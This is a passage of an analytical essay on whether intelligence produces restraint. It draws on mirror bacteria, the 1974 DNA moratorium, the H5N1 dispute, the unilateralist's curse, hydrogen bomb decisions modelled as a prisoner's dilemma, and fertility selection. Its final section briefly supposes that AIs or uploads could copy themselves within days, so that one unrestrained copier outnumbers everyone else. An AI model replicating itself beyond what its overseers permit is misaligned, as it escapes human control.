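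Mirror bacteria are an easy case for restraint. Few laboratories wanted to build them, and the scientists who gave up the goal could carry on with most of their other work. The harm could reach the builders and their families, so the decision required little altruism. Nobody yet knows how to make a mirror bacterium, so these scientists have so far only given up trying to make one, rather than choosing not to do something they were able to do.

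In a brief published by the United Nations on 9 March 2026, the Secretary-General's scientific advisers warned that continued progress could make mirror life cheaper and simpler to create, and so increase "the range of actors who might attempt" it (quoted in Ireland, 2026, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*). Scientists have also not settled which of the steps towards mirror life to rule out. This is harder than renouncing the finished organism, because some of those steps have other uses.

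In July 2026 Ireland reported that no research group was known to be working on mirror organisms. The same month, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) wrote in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* that some laboratories had stated the goal of building a mirror cell. Both can be true if those laboratories have since dropped the goal or have not acted on it. Kalra and colleagues still expect that someone may try, because they reject the warnings, trust their ability to control the risk, or want a weapon. Only the first two are mistakes that better judgment might correct, since someone who wanted a weapon badly enough could fully understand the danger and still try.

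### The DNA moratorium of 1974

The signatories met at Asilomar because biologists had gone there half a century before to discuss an earlier pause. In July 1974, Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined from different organisms. They worried about giving bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance, and about putting DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause tumors, into bacteria that might live in people. Berg had already postponed one of his own experiments with a tumor virus after colleagues objected.

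As far as anyone knows, scientists observed the pause, which lasted about seven months. The Science History Institute's *2025 Gordon Cain Conference* notice describes the 1975 meeting as a discussion at "the dawn of genetic engineering". Most of those present badly wanted to continue their research. They agreed that most of it could resume in laboratories whose precautions matched the estimated risk, including the use of weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory. They kept a few of the most dangerous experiments off limits. The US National Institutes of Health issued formal guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years, as the feared accidents did not happen.

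Berg's group gave up more than the mirror biologists did, because they could already do the experiments and rivals might have overtaken them. But their pause was short, and they stopped worrying once they had a method of containment they trusted. The 38 signatories of 2024 rejected containment as an answer, so their pause has no obvious end. Asilomar is good evidence that competing scientists can hold back while they find out how dangerous something is, but much weaker evidence about whether they would permanently give up something valuable.

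The participants also kept the agenda narrow. The molecular biologist Robert Sinsheimer, whom Inf'OGM quotes, complained in the same year that nobody at Asilomar had explicitly considered the broader social or ethical implications, including the prospect of eventually re-engineering humans. Scientists who are very good at estimating the risk of a leak may have no special insight into whether the research is a good idea at all.

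### Virologists who did not agree

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, reported that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The virus had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including both team leaders, announced a 60-day pause in the work. They extended it to a year and then resumed, arguing that the work would help health officials recognize dangerous strains in nature.

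Other scientists thought they should have stopped for good. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, who later signed the mirror bacteria warning, estimated that each year of such work in one laboratory had between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic. Fouchier replied by calculating that his own laboratory would start less than one pandemic in 33 billion years. Even the lower end of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range is more than three million times higher than his estimate.

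It would be hard to explain that gap by a difference in intelligence. Part of it comes from assumptions about how often precautions fail together, for which there is little data. The people making the estimates also had different interests at stake. Fouchier's laboratory had spent years on the research, and if its benefits were real, stopping would lead to more deaths. The US government suspended funding for some of these experiments from October 2014 to December 2017, and again by presidential order in May 2025. The virologists themselves have never reached an agreement like the one on mirror bacteria.

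### The unilateralist's curse

Disagreement of this kind is dangerous even when everyone means well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider several agents who can each start a project that affects everyone. All care only about the common good, and each acts on a private judgment of whether the project is worthwhile. The project will go ahead more often than it should, because the most optimistic agent can start it alone. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, begins with a similar problem in auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who has most overestimated the item's value.

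Suppose five laboratories consider a project whose true value to the world is −1. Each laboratory's estimate is the true value plus an independent random error, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A laboratory goes ahead if its estimate is above zero, which requires an error greater than 1 and happens about 16 percent of the time. The chance that all five hold back is 0.841⁵, or 42 percent, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is 58 percent.

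If better judgment lowers the standard deviation to 0.5, a laboratory has to err by two standard deviations to go ahead. That happens about 2.3 percent of the time, and the chance that at least one of the five does so falls to 11 percent. The optimists' claim, in its simplest form, is correct here. But the chance also depends on the number of laboratories. With 38 laboratories that have this better judgment, it is back up to 58 percent, which is one reason to worry about techniques getting cheaper.

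*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that agents who know they can be wrong will act more cautiously. If the original five laboratories, with their larger errors, each refused to proceed unless the estimated value was above 1, the chance of a mistake would also be 11 percent. Knowing that one's estimate may be wrong, which is more a matter of wisdom than of intelligence, therefore helps as much here as halving the errors. If the five shared their estimates and all acted on the average, the chance would fall further, to about 1 percent, provided that their errors were independent. The mirror biologists did something like this when they worked through the risks as a group.

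Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity" that would discourage people from acting alone. But a group can also wrongly reject a project that would do good, and *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends acting alone in most cases. That objection is persuasive for ordinary discoveries, where society can correct a mistake afterwards, but weak for a self-replicator that nobody could recall once it was released.

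All of this assumes that the laboratories want the same thing. Suppose instead that whichever laboratory goes ahead expects a private gain of 1.5, in fame, money or military advantage, and adds it to its estimate of the value to the world. The project is as harmful as before, but it is now worth +0.5 to each laboratory.

| | Standard deviation 1 | Standard deviation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One laboratory proceeds, no private gain | 16% | 2.3% |
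| At least one of five proceeds, no private gain | 58% | 11% |
| One laboratory proceeds, private gain of 1.5 | 69% | 84% |
| At least one of five proceeds, private gain of 1.5 | 99.7% | 99.99% |

With the private gain, better judgment makes each laboratory more likely to go ahead, because those that used to hold back did so by mistake. Mirror bacteria would offer their makers little beyond a remarkable achievement, and so far the scientists who understood the danger have held back. Kalra and colleagues worry that rivalry between states could change that. They recommend that the United States commit clearly to not developing mirror life, even if it suspects that others are.

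## The hydrogen bomb and the physicists who opposed or built it

Rivalry between states dominated the decision to build the hydrogen bomb, whereas it has so far played little part in the case of mirror bacteria. In October 1949 the US government asked a committee of eminent scientists whether to try to build the bomb. All eight who met advised against a crash program, but three months later President Truman ordered work to go ahead. By then, Soviet physicists had already started on a bomb of their own.

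An atomic bomb splits heavy nuclei. A hydrogen bomb, which physicists then called the Super, uses an atomic bomb to make light nuclei fuse. Its designers can keep adding deuterium, a cheap form of hydrogen, so only the difficulty of delivering the bomb limits its power. The American test of March 1954 released as much energy as 15 million tons of TNT, a thousand times as much as the Hiroshima bomb.

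### The advisers' report

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, about three years earlier than the Los Alamos weapons laboratory had assumed. The Atomic Energy Commission ran the American weapons program, and Lewis Strauss, one of its five members, called for a hydrogen bomb effort on the scale of the wartime atomic project. The commission consulted its scientific advisers, chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos.

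The General Advisory Committee (1949) opposed developing the hydrogen bomb even though it thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing one within five years. Its members expected a single bomb to devastate hundreds of square miles, and wrote that using it would carry "the policy of exterminating civilian populations" much further than the atomic bomb had. They were not pacifists, since in the same report they asked for more work on atomic bombs for the battlefield and suggested that the country could produce more bomb material.

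They disagreed about how firmly to renounce the Super. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and the president of Harvard, James Conant, wrote that it "should never be produced". The six argued that an American program would not deter the Russians from building one, and that if the Russians did, the large American stock of atomic bombs would be about as effective as a Super for reprisals. They hoped the United States could limit the totality of war by declining to build it and so setting an example.

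The other two, the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but made the more cautious proposal that the United States invite other nations to join it in a pledge not to build one. They thought the pledge could work without inspectors, because instruments would very probably detect another country's test. The full committee had found that nobody could be confident in a design without exploding it, so a country that broke the pledge could hardly avoid testing.

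### The case for building

By October 1945, Edward Teller, a Hungarian-born physicist who had worked on the Super since 1942, had made up his mind. "If the development is possible, it is out of our powers to prevent it," he wrote to Fermi that month. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) traces the campaign for the Super that Teller, the Nobel laureate Ernest Lawrence and others waged in the autumn of 1949. Lawrence and his colleague Luis Alvarez told Senator Brien McMahon that for the first time they feared America might lose a war. Teller warned Los Alamos that if the Russians demonstrated a Super first, "our situation will be hopeless".

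McMahon attacked the moral argument by asking Truman what ethical difference there was between one Super that scorched 1,000 square miles and 143 atomic bombs that destroyed the same area. Lee DuBridge, one of the six, replied to this kind of argument in December. The area a bomb destroys grows only as the two-thirds power of its energy, so a thousand times the energy destroys a hundred times the area. He thought about thirty atomic bombs would probably do as well as a Super against any realistic target. Allowing for materials and effort, he estimated that a Super would be only two or three times cheaper per square mile destroyed. He also asked why a country whose moral position was already bad should make it worse, without claiming that atomic bombs were moral.

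The Joint Chiefs of Staff told Truman that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the bomb and the United States not to. Secretary of State Dean Acheson was baffled after listening to Oppenheimer and asked a colleague, "How can you persuade a paranoid adversary to disarm 'by example'?"

Truman approved the project on 31 January 1950, at a meeting that lasted seven minutes. In a letter that day to David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, Truman (1950) ordered the commission to find out whether a hydrogen bomb was technically feasible, and forbade the release of further official information without his approval. His public *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* promised to continue work on all atomic weapons until there was a satisfactory plan for international control. The order did not yet commit the country to production, but a feasibility program can be hard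 to stop. The National Security Council's *NSC 68*, a strategic review that Truman ordered at the same time, quotes advice to consider whether such a program "prejudges the more fundamental decisions". On 10 March, after learning that the physicist Klaus Fuchs had passed nuclear secrets to Moscow, Truman secretly ordered preparations for production, although nobody yet had a design that worked.

### Able people on both sides

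A memorandum to Truman, reprinted in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, described several scientists as "missionaries for the project" and their opponents as "equally distinguished". Several of the scientists changed sides, and differences in intelligence can't explain that.

Fermi recommended peacetime work on the Super in 1944, joined a panel that opposed it in September 1945, urged it again in early 1947, and called it evil in October 1949. In 1950 he went to Los Alamos to help with the calculations. Lawrence sat on the same panel in 1945 and campaigned for the bomb four years later. So did the physicist Arthur Compton, who had written for the panel that its members would rather lose a war than win it with such a weapon. Galison and Bernstein connect most of these reversals with events. Hiroshima led several of the physicists to oppose the Super, and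 the failure of talks on international control and the Soviet atomic test led some of them to support it again.

Colleagues also influenced the physicists' positions. On 21 October 1949 Oppenheimer wrote that it would be "folly to oppose the exploration of this weapon", but nine days later he signed the majority's opinion against developing it. He later attributed much of this to Conant, who had flatly opposed the bomb. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, was thinking of returning there to work on the Super until he had a long talk with his friend Victor Weisskopf about what a war fought with it would be like. In *The Hydrogen Bomb* (1950) Bethe wrote that people would lose far more than their lives in such a war. He told Los Alamos that developing the bomb was "morally wrong and unwise for our national security". After war broke out in Korea, he agreed to consult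 on the project, hoping to find that the bomb was impossible.

In early 1951 Edward Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a way to make a hydrogen bomb work by using radiation from an atomic bomb to compress the fuel. Oppenheimer later called the design "technically sweet", and said that when you see something like that, you go ahead and argue about what to do with it only after it has succeeded. Intelligence made this dangerous project more attractive, since it took a very good physicist to see how elegant the design was.

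### Teller, Rotblat and Sakharov

Teller understood how destructive the bomb would be as well as anyone did. He wanted to keep Stalin from getting ahead, and he had personal reasons to fear him. *“Different minds” in the jigsaw puzzle of H-bomb story* (Gorelik, 2020) describes how the Soviet police jailed Teller's friend Lev Landau, a physicist and once an ardent communist, in 1938. Teller also badly wanted the bomb to work. He had spent most of the last year of the Second World War on it while his colleagues were finishing the atomic bomb, and Ulam recalled that discouraging calculations once drove Teller to tears. In 1947 Fermi said the project needed someone who had both Teller's ability and "a high degree of pessimism". Teller lobbied hard for Truman's decision, then told other physicists that it wasn't a scientist's job to decide whether to build the bomb.

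Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, went to Los Alamos in 1944. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview*, he says he would never have worked on the atomic bomb if he had not feared that Germany would build one. When he learned late that year that the Germans had given up, he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. The museum calls him the only scientist to quit the Manhattan Project for moral reasons.

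By the time Germany surrendered the following May, his former colleagues knew that the German danger was over, but they stayed. Rotblat writes in *Rotblat Account* that the reason they gave most often was curiosity about whether the calculations were right. Some hoped to end the war with Japan quickly and save American lives. Others agreed that the work should stop but feared for their careers. He thought most had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let other people decide. His own departure did not noticeably delay the bomb, which the laboratory tested less than seven months later. Forty years later, he could not promise that he would behave differently in a similar situation.

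Andrei Sakharov twice turned down offers to leave pure physics, in 1946 and 1947, according to sakharov.space's *Cold War. Hydrogen Bomb*. In 1948 the Soviet authorities assigned him to the hydrogen bomb without giving him a choice, but he became totally absorbed in the work. The American Institute of Physics' *Sakharov on His Intellectual Evolution* quotes him explaining that the physics was superb, but that his certainty that the work was "indispensable" mattered most. He thought it would keep the peace, and he later described his position as practically a mirror image of Teller's.

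Sakharov already knew a great deal about Stalin's arrests and tortures, and slave laborers did most of the building at the places where he worked. Looking back, he wrote that he had unwittingly created "an illusory world to justify myself". His case counts against the hope that very able people can deceive themselves only about distant abstractions.

Sakharov began to hold himself responsible for the radioactive fallout from tests in about 1957. In an essay in The New York Review of Books, he recalled estimating that each megaton exploded in the atmosphere would eventually harm thousands of unknown people. In 1961 he warned the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, in a note that new tests would restart the arms race. At dinner afterward, Khrushchev announced that he would be a slob if he listened to "the likes of Sakharov". Sakharov then helped design the bomb of about 50 megatons that the Soviet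 Union exploded that October, which is still the largest ever detonated. The next year he threatened to resign over a test he considered useless and criminal, but failed to stop it. The government removed him from secret work in 1968, after his essay calling for the two blocs to draw together appeared abroad.

Teller and the young Sakharov each wanted his own country to have the hydrogen bomb, and each saw the other country's bomb as the danger. Rotblat's situation was different because Germany, the rival he had feared, had abandoned its effort to build an atomic bomb.

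### How two well-informed rivals can both build

Suppose each government can build the bomb or refrain. Each ranks the outcomes from best to worst as having the bomb alone (4), neither having it (3), both having it (2), and only its rival having it (1). The American ranking comes first in each cell.

| | Soviet Union refrains | Soviet Union builds |
|---|---|---|
| **United States refrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
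| **United States builds** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the Soviet Union refrains, the United States does better by building (4 instead of 3). If the Soviet Union builds, the United States still does better by building (2 instead of 1). The same reasoning applies to the Soviet Union, so both build and get 2, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if neither built. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises even if neither side misunderstands anything. More intelligent governments with these preferences would build too, perhaps sooner.

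The American advisers did not all have these preferences. The Joint Chiefs' preferences come closest to those in the table, since they wanted the bomb for its offensive and diplomatic uses as well as to match the Russians. The six in the majority thought the United States would be better off without the bomb whatever the Russians did, because it already had enough atomic bombs to retaliate. Fermi and Rabi also ranked a world without the hydrogen bomb highest, but Galison and Bernstein take the two physicists' conditional pledge to imply that the United States would need the bomb if the Soviet Union had it.

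If both governments had shared Fermi and Rabi's ranking, the 3s and 4s in the table would change places. Each government would then do best by matching its rival's choice, so its decision would depend on how much it trusted the rival to refrain. If we treat the ranks as amounts and write *p* for the probability that the rival refrains, refraining is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*) and building is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Refraining is better when *p* is above one half. If being the only side without the bomb is a catastrophe, worth −7 instead of 1, *p* must be above 0.9. Two governments that both wanted a world without the bomb could therefore still build it, because neither was 90 percent sure that the other would refrain.

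Stalin's government probably wanted the hydrogen bomb whatever America did. Gorelik dates its crash program to June 1948, a year and a half before Truman's order, and attributes it largely to a report from Fuchs about American work. Mere talk of such a weapon had alarmed Soviet officials even earlier. According to an article in Physics Today, The Times of London reported a physicist's remark in October 1945 that much bigger bombs were possible, and within a week Soviet intelligence had included the superbomb in a list of questions for Niels Bohr. In 1989 Sakharov wrote that Stalin and his police chief, Lavrenti Beria, would have seen American restraint as a trick or as "a manifestation of stupidity or weakness", and would have taken advantage of it.

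Sakharov knew the Soviet program from the inside, so his account is strong evidence against the majority's hope that the Soviets would follow an American example of restraint. It is weaker evidence against the rest of their case, including their untested argument that America would be safe without the Super even if the Soviets built one.

### What would change the outcome

Verification can make restraint worthwhile even with the preferences in the table. If each side can detect the other's program early enough to match it, a secret program earns 4 only briefly. Both sides then have the bomb, which is worth 2, less than the 3 from keeping the agreement. Under Fermi and Rabi's plan, however, a test would reveal a program only at an advanced stage. The United States took 33 months to get from Truman's order to its first full test, in November 1952, and needed Teller and Ulam's discovery to do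 it. If a Soviet test had come first, the United States would have had to rely on atomic bombs while it caught up.

Later negotiators limited their agreement to what they could check. Talks on a complete test ban had stalled because underground explosions were hard to monitor. In 1962 Sakharov told the minister in charge of the Soviet program about a friend's suggestion to ban tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which would also stop most of the fallout. President Eisenhower had proposed something similar earlier, but the Soviet side had not been interested. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed such a treaty in 1963.

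Repeated dealings help because a side that cheats can lose the other's cooperation later. Suppose the game in the table continues to another round with probability *w*, and either side answers a breach by building in every later round. Keeping the agreement is then worth 3/(1 − *w*) in total. Cheating earns 4 once and 2 in each later round, or 4 + 2*w*/(1 − *w*). Keeping the agreement is at least as good when *w* is one half or more. People in experiments also tend to cooperate more when they expect to meet again. But a country invents the hydrogen bomb only once, and it keeps the knowledge afterward. Tests and deployments recur, which makes them easier to bargain over. The informal halt to testing that began in 1958 lasted nearly three years, and when the Soviet Union broke it in September 1961, the United States resumed its own tests within about two weeks.

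The ranking can also change. A leader who comes to believe that having the bomb alone is worse than a world without it no longer has a reason to build first. Bethe was persuaded of this for a while, and Sakharov turned against the race after seeing the weapons program from inside for about a decade. He still did not favor simply giving the weapons up. The physicist Sidney Drell, who knew him, summarized his principles in Physics Today as accepting that deterrence was inescapable, keeping the two sides equal, negotiating, and building trust through openness.

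### Failure in 1950, or restraint delayed

Some of the ablest scientists alive worked on the hydrogen bomb, and the United States and the Soviet Union both had it within a few years, which supports the view that intelligence does not restrain people. But the advisers who opposed the bomb did not make the decision. After watching Oppenheimer, Bethe and Albert Einstein discuss it on television, Truman remarked that the country needed great intellects but had to balance them with other kinds of people. More intelligent politicians might have listened to the opponents, but they could equally well have listened to Teller, Lawrence or John von Neumann, who supported the bomb. Both sides of the American debate knew how terrible the weapon was, and they disagreed mainly about the Soviet Union and about what risks were worth running.

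The more hopeful reading is that restraint came late. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the world's nuclear arsenals peaked at about 70,300 warheads in 1986 and had fallen to a little over 12,000 by early 2026, including retired warheads awaiting dismantlement. Treaties with inspections, above all the START agreement of 1991, account for much of this reduction of more than 80 percent.

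The timing makes it hard to credit growing insight into the danger. Arsenals went on growing for 23 years after the test ban, although the basic facts about a hydrogen bomb had been public since 1950. They shrank once Mikhail Gorbachev changed Soviet policy and the Cold War ended, which altered what each side wanted and how far it trusted the other. Some of the cuts were also cheap, because a country with 30,000 warheads can scrap most of them and still destroy any enemy. Getting rid of weapons one has no use for is not restraint in the sense used here. The world had fewer than 300 warheads when Truman made his decision, so it still has at least forty times as many. (Nobody has used one in war since 1945, but how much that proves is a separate question.)

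The trend has also weakened. The number of warheads in military stockpiles, not counting retired ones, has begun to rise. New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, allowed each country 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Before the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, Vladimir Putin offered to keep to its main limits for another year if the United States did the same. On the day it expired, Donald Trump rejected an extension and called for a new, better treaty. The following week, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did.

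That is a conditional pledge much like the one Fermi and Rabi proposed, but it is harder to verify. A hydrogen bomb test is difficult to hide, but a country can secretly load extra warheads onto missiles it already has, which is why New START provided for inspections. Trump also wants any new agreement to include China, which would require each country to trust two rivals instead of one, and China refuses to join while its arsenal is so much smaller than those of the United States and Russia.

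## Falling birth rates and selection for people who want more children

A couple deciding whether to have another child doesn't have to keep up with a rival or check that others are honoring a treaty, so birth rates show how much people choose to replicate when the choice is largely their own. In most of the world, people now have too few children to replace themselves, and birth rates have fallen as education and wealth have risen. At first sight, this supports the view that intelligence brings restraint.

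### How far birth rates have fallen

The total fertility rate is the number of children an average woman would have if birth rates at each age stayed as they are. A rich country without migration needs a rate of about 2.1, called the replacement rate, to keep its population steady. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) puts the world rate at 2.25, down from 3.31 in 1990. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick conclude that humanity has probably fallen below replacement for the first time, in an abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026). They put the replacement rate for the whole world at about 2.20 because more children die young in poor countries, according to IntelliNews' *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*. They expect the population to peak at about 9 billion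 around 2056, whereas the UN expects it to reach about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

Fertility in many rich countries is far below replacement. The EU's rate was 1.34 births per woman in 2024, the lowest since the series began in 2001 (Eurostat 2026, *Record-low fertility, with differences across EU regions*). In 2025 the rate was 1.26 in Canada (Alberga 2026, *StatCan says fertility rate remains at the all-time low*) and 1.14 in Japan (Xinhua, *Japan births, fertility rate hit record lows in 2025*). The US birth rate is also at a record low, though women over 30 are having more children (Mann 2026, *U.S. birth rate drops to record low*). Africa, at 4.0, is the only region still above replacement, and the UN expects its rate to fall to 2.0 by 2100 (UN figures cited by Pew Research Center).

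### Education and intelligence

Within a country, women with more education have usually had fewer children, but the difference can be small. *Effect of family background on the educational gradient in lifetime fertility* reports that Finnish women born between 1940 and 1950 had an average of 1.93 children if they had only basic schooling and 1.72 if they had higher education. It is also unclear how much of the difference is caused by education. In American and Danish studies described in a review, *The Biodemography of Fertility*, people who scored higher on intelligence tests and stayed longer in school had their first child later. This pattern came from differences between families, not between siblings, so something about the family may explain both the schooling and the delay.

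Education explains the recent fall in birth rates even less well. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick find that the fall is concentrated in low- and middle-income countries and among poorer, less educated women.

Studies disagree about whether people with higher measured intelligence have more or fewer children. *A systematic review of the state of literature* (Reeve, Heeney and Woodley of Menie, 2018) combined 17 datasets and found a correlation of −0.11 between intelligence and number of children, which would account for about 1 percent of the variation. The link was stronger among women. Most of this research is American. Americans born in the first half of the twentieth century showed no clear pattern, while those born later showed a small to moderate negative relationship.

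Among Scandinavian men, by contrast, those with higher intelligence scores tend to have more children. Kolk and Barclay (2019), in *Cognitive ability and fertility among Swedish men born 1951–1967*, matched the military conscription test scores of 779,146 men with official birth records. Men in the lowest of nine score groups had 1.41 children on average, and those above the median had between 1.87 and 1.89. The gap was wider between brothers, who share a home and many of their genes. Men in the lowest group had 0.56 fewer children than their brothers with average scores, while men in the highest group had 0.09 more.

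*Stability and change in male fertility patterns by cognitive ability* (Bratsberg and Rogeberg, 2023) found the same pattern among Norwegian men born from 1950 to 1981. High scorers became fathers later but ended up with more children. Low scorers were more often childless, but among men with at least two children, they were more likely to have another.

The studies may disagree partly because they count different people. Many of the older ones used surveys or school classes, which tend to miss people with very low scores, and in Sweden and Norway those were the men most likely to have no children. The Scandinavian data are much more complete but leave out women, for whom the negative link between intelligence and fertility is usually stronger. In any case, differences in intelligence can't explain why average fertility among Norwegian men fell from 1.9 to 1.5 over the period, because it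 fell in every score group.

### Why people have fewer children

Even where cleverer people have fewer children, it is rarely because they fear the consequences. The economist Matthias Doepke and his colleagues emphasize how easily women can combine a career with a family, which depends on factors such as childcare policy, flexible jobs and whether fathers help. Hannusch and Yum (2026) also discuss parenting norms and later childbearing. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick think none of the usual explanations fits the worldwide pattern, and suggest that modern life makes it harder to have a third child and easier to have none.

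Many people would like more children than they have. The economist Alícia Adsera points out that people around the world say they want about two on average. Someone who wants two children but has one because of high rent isn't showing restraint in the sense used here.

A better example is the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement. It has very few supporters, who give up having children because they believe humanity harms the rest of nature. Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) mentions them to make a different point, that people with such a conviction leave no descendants to inherit it.

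Falling birth rates count against Tipler's assumption that living things expand whenever they can. Bostrom observes that a man who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate to sperm banks as often as he could. Hardly anyone does, because people want sex, love and children to bring up, and most have no great interest in the number of their descendants. A species can therefore become rich and powerful and still choose not to multiply, but it is unclear how long that would last.

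### The selection argument

People with large families contribute more than their share of the next generation. If the disposition that led them to have large families passes partly to their children, through genes or upbringing, it becomes more common with each generation. This happens even if most people prefer small families at the start and everyone understands the dangers of overcrowding.

Bostrom calls the present an "evolutionary disequilibrium". Human desires evolved when sex usually led to children, and contraception has since broken that connection. If technology and society stayed as they are, he expects people would eventually evolve a direct desire for many children or an instinctive dislike of birth control. Cultures that favor large families might spread even sooner.

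Collins and Page (2018), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, report that studies of twins and families in modern societies mostly attribute between 20 and 40 percent of the variation in family size to genes. The share seems to have been near zero before birth rates fell, because selection had already removed most of the genetic differences that affected family size. Contraception and new ways of living then allowed other differences to influence it, such as how much a person wants children.

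In their model, average fertility changes in each generation by

Δ*f* = *h*²(*θ* − *f*)

where *f* is the average number of children per woman, *h*² is the heritability, and *θ* is the size of the family in which the average child grows up. *θ* is always larger than *f* when families differ in size, since big families contain many children and childless couples contain none. Collins and Page assume that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, for which *θ* is exactly *f* + 1. With their heritability of 0.3, fertility therefore rises by 0.3 children per generation, whatever its starting level. They take a generation to be 30 years, so the EU would need about 75 years to get from 1.34 back to 2.1.

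Using this model for countries that have completed the shift to small families, they projected a world population of 12.4 billion in 2100 instead of 11.3 billion. So far the evidence is against the model, which implies that EU fertility should have risen by about 0.2 children per woman over the past twenty years. Instead, it fluctuated between 1.34 and 1.57 and finished at the bottom of that range. An earlier forecast did worse. *Evolution, Fertility and the Ageing Population* (Collins and Richards, 2012) proposed that a recent rise in fertility in rich countries was the start of a broad return to above-replacement levels, but record lows followed.

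These failures don't refute the argument, because 0.3 children per generation is small compared with the effect of changes in society. World fertility has fallen by more than one child per woman since 1990. Collins and Page warn that new ways of living could delay the recovery. When the economist Robin Hanson discussed their paper on his blog, Overcoming Bias, one of the two replied that heritability is a force against population decline, and that it was fair to ask whether fertility would rise back above replacement.

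### A small group that keeps growing

Cultural selection could work much faster than genetic selection. Bostrom cites the Hutterites, a communal Christian sect in North America who opposed all birth control and whose women had nine children on average in the mid-twentieth century. The Amish, a larger group, have grown from roughly 180,000 in 2000 to more than 400,000 today, or over 3 percent a year, even though about 15 percent of their children leave. They make up about 0.1 percent of the US population.

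In a world of 8 billion people, a group of that relative size would start with 999 other people for each member. If the group grew by 3 percent a year while everyone else shrank by 0.5 percent, the ratio of members to others would grow by a factor of 1.03/0.995, or about 1.035, each year. The group would equal everyone else in number after *t* years, where 1.035ᵗ = 999, so *t* = ln 999 / ln 1.035, or about 200 years.

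| Year | Group (millions) | Everyone else (millions) | Group's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 7,992 | 0.1% |
| 50 | 35 | 6,220 | 0.6% |
| 100 | 154 | 4,841 | 3% |
| 150 | 674 | 3,768 | 15% |
| 200 | 2,955 | 2,933 | 50% |

In this example, world population falls for almost 150 years before it starts to grow. A demographer with only the first century of data would see steady decline and a religious minority of 3 percent.

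### What would stop it

The example assumes that nobody leaves the group and that its birth rate never changes. Suppose instead that the group would grow at 3 percent if every child stayed, that generations are 25 years apart, and that people who leave adopt the majority's birth rate.

| Children who leave | Group's yearly growth | Time to overtake the majority |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 200 years |
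| 15% | 2.3% | about 255 years |
| 25% | 1.8% | about 330 years |
| 50% | 0.2% | never, because its share levels off near 20% |
| 60% | −0.7% | never, because it shrinks |

If more than about 35 percent of its members leave, the group can never become a majority, because those who leave keep adding to the rest of the population.

Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, state that if nobody joins from outside, a high-fertility group grows only when the number of daughters per woman, multiplied by the share who keep their mothers' preferences, is more than 1. In their example where people also join, women of the high-fertility type have 1.2 daughters each, and 80 percent of those daughters remain in the type. Women of the low-fertility type have 0.33 daughters each, and a quarter of those daughters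 switch to the high-fertility type. In the long run, about three-quarters of the population belongs to the high-fertility type, but the population still shrinks by a little over 1 percent per generation. Daughters resemble their mothers throughout, so this resemblance doesn't prove that growth will return.

The Amish are growing despite the people who leave, since their growth rate of over 3 percent already accounts for those departures. The more serious doubt is whether any group can keep its birth rate high for 200 years. If the group in the example switched to the majority's birth rate after a century, it would stay at 3 percent of the population from then on.

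Many groups known for large families now have fewer children. Hutterite families are much smaller than they were in 1950. Bostrom cites a study that found Catholic women had about 20 percent more reproductive success than other women, but most of the EU regions where women now average less than one child are in Spain, Poland and Italy, which are historically Catholic. Arenberg and colleagues found that fertility fell by about 20 percent between American women born in the 1940s and those born in the 1970s, among the religious and the nonreligious alike. They also found declines in 46 of 48 mostly poorer countries. In India, fertility fell in all 16 groups of women they compared, divided by region, religion, education and whether they lived in a city.

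A group that grew into a large share of the population through high birth rates would also have to live differently. The Amish can rely on other people's hospitals, factories and armies while they are 0.1 percent of the population, but they could not at 50 percent. Running a modern country might then lead them to adopt the habits that make families small.

In humans, selection for wanting more children is real but slow, and cultural changes have easily outweighed it so far. But to keep fertility low indefinitely, societies may have to keep producing new reasons to have few children, because each old reason gradually has less influence on a population descended from the people it affected least.

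### Minds that can be copied

Bostrom extends the argument to uploads, which are minds made by scanning a human brain in detail and simulating it on a computer. Nobody can do this yet. An upload could copy itself almost instantly, and the copy would be an adult from the start. Bostrom suggests that a population of uploads could double in days or less, and that artificial intelligences could reproduce just as quickly.

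At Amish rates of growth, a population doubles in a little over 20 years. If one upload and all its copies doubled every week, there would be more than 8 billion of them after 33 weeks. If a million uploads existed and all but one refused to make copies, that one and its copies would outnumber the rest in 20 weeks. Restraint would have to be nearly universal, as it would for space probes.

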